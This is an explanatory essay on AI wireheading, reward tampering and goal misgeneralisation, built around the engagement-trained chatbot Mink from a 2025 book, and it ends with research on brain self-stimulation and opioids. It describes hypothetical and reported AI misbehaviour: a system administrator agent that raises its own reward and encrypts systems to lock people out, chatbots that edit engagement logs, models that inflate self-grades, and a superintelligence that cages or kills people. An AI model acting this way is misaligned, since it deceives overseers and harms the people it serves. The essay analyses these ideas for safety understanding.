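# Wireheading and the engagement-trained superintelligence: would an AI keep dealing with people or take its reward directly?

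## Reward signals, engagement and the meaning of wireheading

In artificial intelligence, wireheading means that a system trained by reward takes the reward directly instead of doing the work its designers wanted to encourage. The word comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with an electrode in the brain learned to stimulate themselves. Researchers have long asked whether an advanced AI would do something similar, and the question is especially relevant to systems whose reward comes from dealing with people.

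A company might train a chatbot to keep its users talking by rewarding it for each minute of conversation. If the chatbot later became superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, it might keep talking with people, fill its servers with artificial partners that never log off, or stop conversing and write a very large number wherever the company records the minutes. Writers on AI risk have told a similar story about an invented chatbot called Mink. The likely outcome depends on what training has made the system pursue. Discussions of this are easily confused because several different failures have overlapping names.

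### How training by reward works

Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarises reinforcement learning as a loop in which a system observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a reward, and changes its behaviour to get more reward next time. For the chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, the action is its next reply, and the reward is the number of minutes the conversation lasts.

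Suppose a chatbot earns one point of reward for each minute a chat lasts, and three users who open with the same message chat for 4, 6 and 14 minutes. One common method, which the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes for a language model aimed at programmers, compares each reward with the average of the others. The 14-minute chat then scores 14 − 5 = +9, the 6-minute chat 6 − 9 = −3, and the 4-minute chat 4 − 10 = −6. The training program adjusts the neural network's weights so that replies like those in the long chat become more probable and replies like those in the shorter chats become less probable. After many rounds, the chatbot produces whatever sort of reply has tended to go with long conversations.

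In the general theory, training looks for the behaviour with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. As Lambert explains, the usual training of chatbots on human preferences greatly simplifies this. Each episode is one prompt and one reply, the reply gets a single score, and it has no influence on the next prompt. This simplification no longer applies when a chatbot is rewarded for conversation length, because a reply in the second minute can affect what the user does in the twentieth. The training therefore favours steering the user over time, which scoring single replies does not do directly.

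The policy is the trained system, viewed as a rule that turns situations into actions. The *Introduction* to Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook on reinforcement learning calls it the core of the agent because it alone is enough to determine behaviour. Physically, it is a large file of weights on the machines that generate replies. The reward function is the rule or program that computes the reward. For the chatbot, it could be a few lines of code that subtract the time of the first message from the time of the last. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes it as typically a program running on a nearby computer. A reward model is a neural network that developers train on human judgements to predict which outputs people prefer, and then use as the reward function. Its weights are in a separate file from the policy's.

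Published accounts of real systems show how separate these parts can be. The developers of Mellum 2 keep the weights under training on one group of machines, generate answers on another, and send each answer over the network to grading services that can run on a different cluster. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes one module that generates answers, another that loads the reward model, and a third that computes rule-based rewards. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a looser separation, in which the components that generate answers also obtain the score, either from a remote server or by a simple local calculation. In all three systems, the reward function sits outside the network under training. The comparison with an electrode in the brain is therefore a little strained, since a chatbot trying to raise its own score would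 have to reach into another program, often on another computer.

Textbook theory rules out wireheading by definition. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the computation of reward outside the agent, because that computation defines the agent's task and so must be something the agent can't change arbitrarily. This limits the agent's control but not its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still find the task hard, just as a person may understand how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. The convention is sensible for a boat in a video game, but for a very capable program on a networked computer it assumes that the program can't tamper with whatever computes its reward. Wireheading is one possible result if that assumption fails.

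### Three ways for the chatbot to go wrong

Suppose the chatbot flatters its users, ends every reply with a question, and holds back the useful answer until the tenth minute. The log of minutes is accurate and the reward code does what the programmer wrote. This is specification gaming, because the fault lies in using minutes as a stand-in for good service. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) recounts a well-known real case, in which an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in a small circle, collecting points from the same targets and crashing into other boats instead of racing.

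Suppose the chatbot gains access to the database and changes a four-minute chat into a four-hundred-minute one after the user has left. It no longer needs to flatter anyone. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of editing reward tampering, a term that explicitly excludes gaming. They divide it by what the agent interferes with: the reward function (here, the code that subtracts the times) or the information the function receives (the times themselves), as when the chatbot edits the log. Everitt and Hutter's earlier report describes an imagined automated system administrator that finds a variable in the computer's memory whose value tracks its own reward perfectly. It raises the variable, then begins encrypting the whole system with its own secret key so that nothing can lower it again. The encryption is worrying because the agent now has a reason to keep people out.

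The remaining failure, goal misgeneralisation, is harder to see because it can occur even when the log is accurate and the reward function is exactly what the designers wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a model behaving as though it were optimising an unintended goal, despite correct feedback in training, while keeping the skills that the intended goal would need. In one example, an agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following, steering round obstacles as competently as before, and accumulated negative reward even though it could observe the reward.

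Another of their examples is closer to a chatbot. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Every sample included a question to the user, and the model asked one even when the expression was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns. It asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The model picked up this habit from the samples in its prompt and not from reward, so misgeneralisation does not depend on reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues use "goal" to mean only that the behaviour can be viewed as solving some task, and they do not require any inner desire.

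In the engagement chatbot's training, long conversations might usually have involved long, emotional messages. A system that came to pursue such messages would collect about as much reward as one that pursued minutes of conversation, and the two would look the same in the log. If it could later produce the messages without any users, it might do so. The recorded minutes could then fall to zero, but that would give it no reason to stop.

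The distinction between gaming and tampering becomes awkward when the reward is engagement. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state in order to generate more "likes". If that is true, they write, and if the intended task is to serve useful content, then the algorithms already tamper with their reward process. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that makes a lonely user dependent on it has interfered with an input to its reward, since the user's state of mind affects how many minutes they spend with it. But the user is also the person the chatbot is supposed to deal with, and on that view dependence is an ugly case of gaming. No fact about the software settles which view is right. It seems more natural to count flattery as gaming so long as the log and the code remain untouched, but the distinction is less clear here than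 in a boat race.

### Where wireheading begins

In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), Stuart Armstrong tests the term on an imagined AI that controls the weather and receives reward for raising air pressure. He counts it as clear wireheading if the AI rewrites its own reward counter, alters the wire leading into the counter, threatens the people who decide what goes on the wire, seizes the world's barometers and sets them to record high pressure, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would also raise the pressure, and would surely be a disaster, but Armstrong does not consider it a central example of wireheading. In that case the AI changes the atmosphere on the same scale as the task, whereas in the others it changes only the measurement.

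Armstrong therefore defines wireheading as manipulating "some narrow measurement channel" that was supposed to measure the implicit goal, but no longer does, instead of moving towards that goal. "Narrow" has no exact threshold. If the domes grow and merge until a single dome covers the planet, the AI is no longer wireheading, but there is no particular size at which it stopped. One reader replied that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, so the doubtful cases would not arise. That may well be right about what an AI would build, but it does not make the concept more precise. Armstrong also discusses a real hard case, the circling boat in CoastRunners. He thinks this is probably not wireheading, because hitting targets is most of what there is to do in that game, but that similar circling in a much richer game such as SimCity would look a lot more like it.

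He also points out that whether this counts as wireheading depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted only high readings, the AI that seized the barometers did its job. The same test applies to artificial conversation partners. One fake account that never logs off is like a dome over a single barometer. A billion artificial partners in continuous conversation may be like the dome over the planet, provided the company wanted conversation as such. If it wanted people to be talking, the artificial partners only fake the measurement, however many there are. The distinction makes no difference to users, since the chatbot has stopped dealing with them either way.

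Everitt and Hutter draw the boundary differently and use the term "wireheading" fairly narrowly. They call directly increasing the reward variable the "quintessential" wireheading problem. They allow that corrupting the reward function offers further "wireheading" opportunities, a use of the word they put in quotation marks, and note that this may have more lasting effects than corrupting the reward signal, which affects only the current step. They treat badly specified reward functions and corrupted observations as separate problems. Corrupted observations include the case of a surveillance system that short-circuits its cameras so that it sees no crime.

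Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, define wireheading as any corruption of the agent's internal structure that secures maximal reward without achieving the designer's goal. This covers all of the tampering and more, because the structure includes the reward signal, the reward function, the observations and even the agent's beliefs. A cleaning robot rewarded for believing that the room is tidy, for example, could edit the part of its memory that stores the belief. The three authors concede that their formal definition may also include a few desirable cases, such as an agent that repairs a mistake in its own reward function.

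Majha and colleagues' conjecture that specification gaming is the only other kind of misalignment is more questionable. The sphere-following agent looks like a counterexample, since it pursued the wrong thing even though its reward was correct and it did not tamper with the reward mechanism. But their paper reasons about idealised agents that maximise reward by construction, which therefore cannot have picked up some other goal in training, as a neural network trained by trial and reward might.

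The most recent of these definitions, in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026), is manipulating the measurement process instead of optimising the task. The paper treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, which means getting high reward in ways the designers did not intend. Africa and Ting trained two small language models to answer a question and then grade their own answer. When the grade served as the reward, the Llama-3.1-8B model's reward on a summarising task climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. The model's grade on that task exceeded its accuracy by as much as about 0.92 when the grade set the reward, but still by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward, so a large part of the inflation looks like ordinary overconfidence.

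It is debatable whether even the rest counts as wireheading. The models did not have to break into anything, because the experimenters had made turning up the reward one of the available actions. The result could equally be described as gaming a reward function that was hopeless from the start. Africa and Ting still give a good reason to distinguish gaming from wireheading, because gaming calls for a better-specified reward, while wireheading calls for a design that prevents the agent from gaining control of its reward at all. For that purpose, it is clearest to reserve "wireheading" for direct stimulation of an agent's own reward signal and to use "reward tampering" for the wider family.

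### Two arguments under one name

Much of the literature distinguishes these terms less carefully. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, remark that reward tampering "can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization". They cite an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a game level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The comparison makes some sense, because a chatbot that has learned to raise the number in its engagement log behaves in training just like one that has learned to keep people talking. The two behave differently only when they can alter the log.

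The label "wireheading" covers two arguments with different premises. The first is that the system will seize the reward signal. Its premises are that training produces an agent that pursues its reward, that a sufficiently capable agent could control the channel through which the reward arrives, and that controlling this channel would yield more reward, more reliably, than serving people. The chatbot would then have no use for conversation with people or substitutes, except perhaps as a way of gaining access to the log.

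The other argument is that the system will want the wrong thing. Many different goals would earn the same reward in training, so reward cannot distinguish between them. The chatbot ends up pursuing something that accompanied long chats in training, and once it is more powerful, it finds a way to get more of it than users ever supplied. Such a system would have no reason to edit the log, except to stop its trainers from changing it. This argument needs a weaker premise, because it requires only that training miss the intended goal, not that the system end up wanting reward itself. It also predicts less about the users, because some of the wrong goals a chatbot might acquire would still require living people and others would not.

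## A superintelligent chatbot trained on engagement

Mink is a chatbot in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for about twenty years, and they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Mink's makers train it to maximise user engagement. The blogger Scott Alexander retells its story in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. In every version, Mink becomes superintelligent and brings about the outcome it reliably steers towards, but that outcome differs between versions.

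### Four versions of Mink

In the simplest version, Mink's goal is to have engaged human users. It puts people in cages and makes them chat day and night, constantly expressing delight at how much fun they are having. People survive because the goal requires them. The only assumption is that training has given Mink exactly the goal its makers measured, with no concern for anything they left out. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a toy example with no complications and do not expect a real system to be so simple.

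Their "one minor complication" is that Mink prefers artificial partners to real ones, much as some men prefer an anime character to a real woman. Mink kills everyone and then talks only to AIs it has built to be perfectly engaged and delighted. This assumes that Mink cares about the qualities of a good conversation partner, not about whether the partner is human. If every user in training was a person, training would never have distinguished between these two preferences.

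An AI's loss of interest in people doesn't by itself explain why it would kill them. In an interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares argues that an AI can probably get more of what it wants with more sunlight and more computers, and that people die as a side effect of the construction, like ants under a skyscraper.

In the scenario with "one modest complication", Mink's engagement detector responds most strongly to odd inputs that are far from any real conversation. Mink spends eternity having its artificial partners send it variations on "SolidGoldMagikarp", a nonsense string that made some earlier language models misbehave, and people have no part in this future. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these inputs to opioids, which can activate the human reward system more strongly than ordinary rewarding activities do. Biologists call an artificial input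 that triggers a stronger response than the natural one a supernormal stimulus.

In the "one big complication" case, Mink ends up preferring angry partners to happy ones, which nobody would have guessed from the way its makers trained it. Alexander's retelling compares this preference to the peacock's tail, a large and burdensome ornament that sexual selection produced for no practical use. This case assumes that the path from a training target to a learned preference can be too indirect for anyone to predict. What happens to people is less clear, since either angry captives or programs built to be angry would satisfy the preference. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real system to have many complications of various sizes, so they don't offer any of the four cases as a forecast.

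All four Minks could behave identically in training. A Mink that preferred garbled strings would still tell its makers that it wanted good chats with people, because that answer keeps them happy. It might even believe this. In Alexander's retelling, a woman who had never heard of opioids would sincerely say that she wanted ordinary human things and not heroin.

### Whether any version of Mink wireheads

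Only the version with the garbled strings looks like wireheading. "Engagement detector" could mean the company's log of minutes and the code that turns those minutes into reward. If Mink flooded that detector, it would be tampering with its reward. The story makes more sense if the detector is a part of Mink's own network that formed in training and responds when a conversation is going well.

The string-loving Mink would gain nothing by editing the company's log, as a system that wanted reward might, because the strings satisfy a preference that training left in its weights. It is a case of goal misgeneralisation in which the system has learned to like a supernormal stimulus. Armstrong's broader definition of wireheading, the manipulation of a narrow measurement channel, might still include it. But Mink's makers never set up the internal detector to measure anything, and probably do not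 know it exists.

The comparison with opioids obscures the difference between liking something and being trained by a signal. In people, the two are close together, because the brain circuits that respond to a drug also help teach the person what to do next. In a chatbot like Mink, they can be in different programs on different machines. The story therefore illustrates how training on a target can instil some other goal, but it provides almost no evidence that an AI would seize its reward signal.

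### The argument behind the story

The reasoning that leads from engagement training to a world without people has roughly four premises:

1. Training changes a network according to how it behaves, without checking what goal produced the behaviour.
2. Many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training.
3. A much more capable system has options that never came up in training, and some of them satisfy its goal better than the trained behaviour does.
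4. Living people, and especially people whose lives are going well, are rarely the best means to what the system then wants.

If all four are true, a superintelligence trained this way would probably stop serving people, and if it could reshape the world, it would have no reason to leave room for them.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the first premise with the example of squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the book's website. A squirrel could hide nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed in spring, but such a plan requires a brain that understands winter. An urge to hide nuts was much easier for natural selection to produce, and it worked. They argue that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, similarly tends to strengthen whatever mechanism most easily improves the behaviour. A user's thumbs-up fits "do what helps the user" and "do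 what makes the user approve" equally well.

*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was …* illustrates the second premise with an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours, and most likely it would have a jumble of such preferences. The same page describes an AI's present behaviour as a balance between many internal drives. That balance depends partly on how intelligent the system is and how far it controls its own inputs, so a large change in either could produce very different behaviour. This is the third premise, and it is the one that explains how a helpful chatbot becomes Mink.

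### Contraception and sweeteners

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that something like this has already happened to humans. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and people ended up with a taste for sugar, a sex drive and a desire for status, none of which is a desire for descendants as such. This hardly mattered in the ancestral environment, where sweet things were usually nutritious and sex often led to children. Later, people invented junk food and contraception. Artificial sweetener is an even clearer example than junk food, because it supplies the taste with almost none of the calories that once made the taste useful. Mink's artificial partners similarly supply the signs of an engaged user without the user.

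Sperm and egg banks would let some people have hundreds of offspring, yet people aren't rushing to donate. The website also reports an informal online poll in which a "shady superbeing" offers, for one dollar, to have a million children born next year, each with one of the respondent's chromosomes. Of more than 1,500 people who answered, 48.9% refused. A parent normally passes on 23 chromosomes to each child, so the offer was genetically equivalent to about 43,000 children. (Yudkowsky and Soares divide by 46 instead and get 21,739.) At a price of $10,000, only 30% accepted.

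They advise against taking the poll too seriously, because some people may have distrusted the superbeing and Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are an unusual group. The result fits the claim that many people care only weakly about reproduction as such. But about half of the respondents accepted at a dollar, so the poll doesn't show total indifference.

In the Clearer Thinking interview, Soares uses the comparison to explain why good behaviour today reassures him so little. An observer of early humans might have thought that they cared about reproduction, or that they cared about other things and would one day invent birth control. Both theories predict that early humans would have plenty of children, so seeing those children wouldn't favour either theory. The observer would need to look at odd cases, such as people gorging on honeycomb. This seems right, but it also means that the good behaviour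 of current chatbots is no evidence that they have Mink's kind of preferences, so the case for those preferences needs other evidence.

### How gradient descent differs from natural selection

Much of the criticism concerns whether evolution is a good guide to AI training. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of disaster at about 5%, thinks it is not. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he points out that the animals of one generation perform many billions of learning steps and then die, and what they learned is lost. Selection only slightly changes the mix of inherited traits. On this view, evolution produces a learner, and most of its further development comes from its own experience. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the network that people will use.

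In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope argues that evolution could not tie our ancestors' rewards to genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model does acquire concepts of what people value. Evolution also couldn't discourage a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, but developers can put a tempting alternative into training and penalise the model for choosing it. Pope concludes that developers should not reward AIs for bad actions.

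Mink's makers could follow this advice by including artificial partners in its training and giving no reward for talking to them. That might well prevent the version of Mink that replaces its users. It would do less about garbled strings, because there are far too many possible strings to test and nobody knows which ones matter. Engagement training itself also goes against the advice, because rewarding a chatbot for each minute of conversation rewards it for flattery and for keeping people up late. A defence of careful training therefore does not extend to Mink.

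Pope and Nora Belrose made a broader case in their essay "AI is easy to control", in which they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, as Steven Byrnes recounts in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. They argue partly that AIs are "white boxes", because developers have access to every weight. Soares replied in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that having the weights is very different from understanding what goes on in them, and that research into this is slow. Pope answered in a comment on those quick takes that Soares had missed the point, because an optimiser with direct use of the weights can control a system better than one that sees only its behaviour, even if the person running it doesn't understand how the system works inside.

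Pope is right that these are different claims, but his version does not remove the first premise. Gradient descent is very good at raising the training score because it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it. But if two goals earn the same score on every training conversation, those calculations don't favor either one. Which goal emerges depends on which the network learns more easily, and neither side can yet say how easily it would learn a goal like "keep real people talking".

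Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and gradient descent differ, but argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that the differences make matters worse. A human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and has to produce a whole brain. With so little room, the simplest way to build a creature that looked like a good friend may have been to build one that cared about its friends. Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights directly and can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly talk without the caring. They present this as a suspicion, but it is a reason to doubt that better optimisation brings better motives.

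*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* replies to the book's fourth chapter that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A breeder has a purpose, can inspect the animals and can decide not to breed from the ones that bite. This is a better description of what AI companies do. But no breeder has had to ask what a dog would want if it became far more intelligent than the breeder. A breeder who selects for the wrong trait also gets the wrong dog, and Mink's developers selected for how long users spent talking to it.

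Whether evolution failed is also disputed. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was a huge success by evolution's own measure, and that if intelligence usually worked against reproduction, there should be traces of intelligent species that died out. Humans are indeed very numerous, but Soares points to falling birth rates in rich countries, and which view looks right depends on when one counts. Only one species has ever built a technological civilisation, so the record is too thin to show what usually happens.

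### Human text and familiar motives

Other objections concern the second premise, in particular how strange the goals that fit the training would be. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review in Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier observes that today's most capable AIs learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking, and that when they have acted against people's interests, their motives have not been especially alien. She writes that chatbots flatter users into dependence for the comprehensible reason that flattery increases engagement, which makes money. She adds that overtly hostile behaviour was vanishingly rare, even though ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time.

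Profit explains why a company might train or tolerate a flattering chatbot, but not what the chatbot pursues, which could be approval, long replies, or a certain upbeat tone. Most of the Mink story also relies on motives that are easy to understand. Caging people to keep them talking is horrible, but the reason for it is clear, as is the reason for preferring a partner who is always delighted. Collier's objection is mainly a problem for the version of Mink that likes anger.

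Joe Carlsmith makes a related point in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. Because models first learn from a vast amount of human text, they must understand early on what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty", so later training can draw on those concepts. This gives some reason to expect that the simplest goal fitting the training would be one people would recognise. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that understanding an idea is different from acting on it, just as a person can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

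*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* cites odd behaviour in existing systems as evidence. It notes that chatbots which feed a user's delusions will also call that harmful if asked in general terms, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box in a misguided attempt to protect them. The box resembles Mink's cages, but the model may simply have been following instructions clumsily. Such cases show that a model does not always act on its stated values, but they don't show what a much more capable model would want.

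Carlsmith also doubts that safety requires getting an AI's long-term goals exactly right. He thinks the aim should be systems that follow instructions safely and have no far-reaching goals of their own, which leaves more room for error. Engagement training is a poor way to build such systems because it rewards a chatbot for steering a person over many turns of conversation, which is different from doing what the person asked.

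### How suddenly new options would arrive

Collier also objects that the book depends on a fast takeoff, a sharp jump from subhuman to superhuman ability, and barely defends that assumption. She argues that if progress is more continuous, people will have more than one chance to correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay, saying that his arguments don't need a fast takeoff, but Collier disagrees. Soares likewise told Clearer Thinking that a runaway loop of self-improvement is "not central at all" to his thesis.

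Both sides have a point about Mink. The third premise requires only that new options eventually appear. A chatbot that could build better partners than its users might stop dealing with the users, whether it took a week or ten years to get there. But speed affects whether anyone could intervene. If Mink improved slowly, it might begin to favour bots among its users while its makers could still retrain it. They would have to notice the change first, which would be hard if their logs counted bots as users and so showed excellent engagement.

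Alexander takes a position between the two. He thinks the book does "a remarkably good job" of explaining how an AI could end up with the wrong goals, and he recommends it to ordinary readers, but he puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%. He finds the book's later story of an AI takeover unconvincing, because in it a new technique suddenly makes a single system much more capable. He expects many competing AIs to improve over years, and says that after arguing with Yudkowsky and Soares he still does not understand why they expect such an abrupt change.

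### Whether people would still be useful

The fourth premise is weaker for a chatbot than for most other systems. An AI trained to design bridges has little reason to end up wanting anything to do with people, but a chatbot's training is full of them, and some goals that fit that training can be satisfied only by living people. The Mink that builds cages has such a goal. Its captives are alive but not flourishing, which shows why Yudkowsky and Soares speak of flourishing people and not just living ones.

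*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* considers an AI that cares about people a little, enough to spend a billionth of the universe's resources on letting free people get what they want. It argues that even this might go badly, because the AI's other preferences would affect how it treated the people it kept. Soares compares this to what happened to wolves, which humans bred into dogs because they liked some things about them. A Mink with a slight fondness for real users might similarly keep a human population and breed it, over generations, to find chatting with Mink delightful.

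All of this assumes that Mink's goals can never be fully satisfied. Most human ambitions do not require conquering the planet, and a chatbot whose goals were satisfied by a thousand good conversations a day would have little use for the land and energy that people live on. Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume limitless goals, but the first three premises do not establish them. Still, engagement training is more likely to produce such goals than training on a task that ends, like painting a barn, because it rewards every extra minute without a ceiling.

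## What brain electrodes and opioids do, and what the analogy shows

Comparisons between AI and drug users draw on a handful of medical cases and about seventy years of animal experiments. The findings are more mixed than people who make the comparison usually suggest.

### Rats and patients with electrodes

In 1953 James Olds, then at McGill University, put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open field and pressed a hand-held button to give it quarter-second shocks. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last shock. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), Olds and Milner reported that such stimulation works as a reward and that rats will learn to press a lever to get it.

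*Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, a later review (Olds, 1958), gives figures for how often rats pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains. Each rat was in a small box with the pedal. A press sent current into its brain for at most half a second, after which the rat had to let go and press again to get more. With the current off, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mainly because it lay in front of the only opening, and at most five times an hour after that. With the current on, the rate depended on the electrode's position. It was about 200 an hour at some sites near the front of the brain, often around 5,000 in the rear of the hypothalamus, a region that helps regulate hunger and sex, and as high as 7,000, or almost two presses a second, in part of the midbrain. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats sought stimulation at only 36 sites, avoided it at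 11 and did neither at the other 29.

To test whether the rats were pressing the pedal compulsively just because they were shut in a small box, Olds put it at the end of a maze. The rats' average time to reach it fell from over 100 seconds on the first run of the first day to 12 seconds on the first run of the fourth. They had not yet been stimulated that day, so they must have been running towards something they remembered. Other rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. They endured far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal.

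One rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed for stimulation more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Another rat, whose electrode was farther forward, pressed 1,000 times when it had access for one hour a day, and still only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. Some kinds of direct stimulation therefore seem to leave an animal satisfied.

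In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats a limited period each day in which both food and brain stimulation were available. Some rats chose stimulation to the point of starvation. The time limit matters because a rat could not stimulate itself first and eat later, but these rats still ignored food within reach when they were hungry.

The human evidence is thin. In the early 1960s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported on two patients who each had several electrodes in their brains, according to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). His paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, concluded that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. In 1972, in a notorious attempt to change a 24-year-old man's homosexuality, Heath gave him a stimulator, and the man protested whenever the researchers took it away.

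*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to treat chronic pain. The electrode also produced erotic sensations. According to the passage that Mind Hacks quotes, she used it all day at her worst, neglecting her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She often tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged others to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded it back. This is the closest case to a human wirehead in the medical literature, but it involves only one woman, who was already in chronic pain.

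### How opioids raise dopamine

Opioids act on the same reward system chemically. The body makes its own opioids, such as endorphins, which attach to receptors on nerve cells and make those cells less active. Morphine attaches to the same receptors, and the body converts heroin largely into morphine. In the ventral tegmental area, a small region of the midbrain, some cells restrain neighbouring cells that release the chemical dopamine. Opioids make the restraining cells less active, so the dopamine cells fire more and more dopamine reaches the nucleus accumbens, a region that helps turn the sight or thought of a reward into an effort to get it. The drug therefore raises dopamine without the person eating, making a friend or doing anything else that normally raises it.

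With repeated use, the same dose of a drug has less effect. This tolerance develops partly because cells adjust to the drug. When the drug is gone, the adjustments remain for a while and make the person ill, which is called withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, dispute the long-held view that addiction is mostly an attempt to avoid withdrawal. They point out that people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and that cocaine is addictive although its withdrawal is fairly weak.

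Their own theory emphasises sensitisation, an increase in a drug's effect with repeated use. They argue that in vulnerable people the dopamine system reacts more and more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it, and that this can last for years. Tolerance and sensitisation can occur in the same person because different effects of a drug change in different directions, so the pleasure may fade while the urge to take the drug grows.

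Other rewards may keep their appeal as an opioid gains in importance, at least at the level of single cells. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (2025) reported that dopamine neurons in rats given an opioid were more active at rest and responded more strongly to signs of both drug and non-drug rewards.

### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues tested this by watching rats' faces. Like human babies, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. The researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they licked their lips as usual when an experimenter put sugar solution into their mouths. Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine is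 necessary for "wanting" a reward and not for "liking" it. They use quotation marks because they mean brain processes that may be unconscious. Similarly, Parkinson's patients, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to the taste of chocolate milkshakes.

Wanting can also increase without liking. Stimulating the dopamine system makes rats pursue food more without making them like it more. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both were worthless, yet pressed the cocaine button more often. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) adds that the circuits for liking are small and fragile, whereas those for wanting are large and robust, which may be why intense desires are more common than intense pleasures.

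Thousands of presses an hour show that something keeps a rat pressing, but not that the rat is in bliss. This is consistent with Heath's finding about his patients. It also makes the comparison with AI a little easier in one way, because we do not have to assume that a program enjoys its reward to ask whether it would pursue it.

### How often drugs win

Heroin carries a serious risk of addiction, but most people who try it do not become addicted. Robinson and Berridge put the addiction rate at 25–40% of those who try heroin, and say that under 4% of people prescribed opioids for pain develop problems. They also say that many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties.

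The best-known animal evidence that addiction is not inevitable comes from Rat Park, a series of experiments that Bruce Alexander and colleagues began in Canada in the late 1970s. They compared rats in small individual cages with rats housed together in an 8.8-square-metre enclosure with boxes, tubes and a climbing pole. Both groups first had only morphine solution to drink, and later could choose between it and water on certain days. The isolated rats generally drank more morphine on those days.

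The popular version of Rat Park, in which happy rats refuse drugs, is much too simple. Gage and Sumnall point out in *Rat Park* that the first experiment began with only 32 rats, and by its end the group that drank the most morphine consisted of two females. The researchers weighed the isolated rats' bottles but counted drops for the others, so leaks could have created part of the difference. When morphine was the only drink, the rats in the enclosure drank more of it (18.6 milligrams per rat) than the isolated rats did (13.3). A separate 1976 experiment found that a richer environment made no difference to morphine use and was associated with more cocaine use. In 1996 Petrie repeated one of the Rat Park studies and found that isolated rats drank substantially less morphine than Alexander's had, perhaps because the strain of rats had changed.

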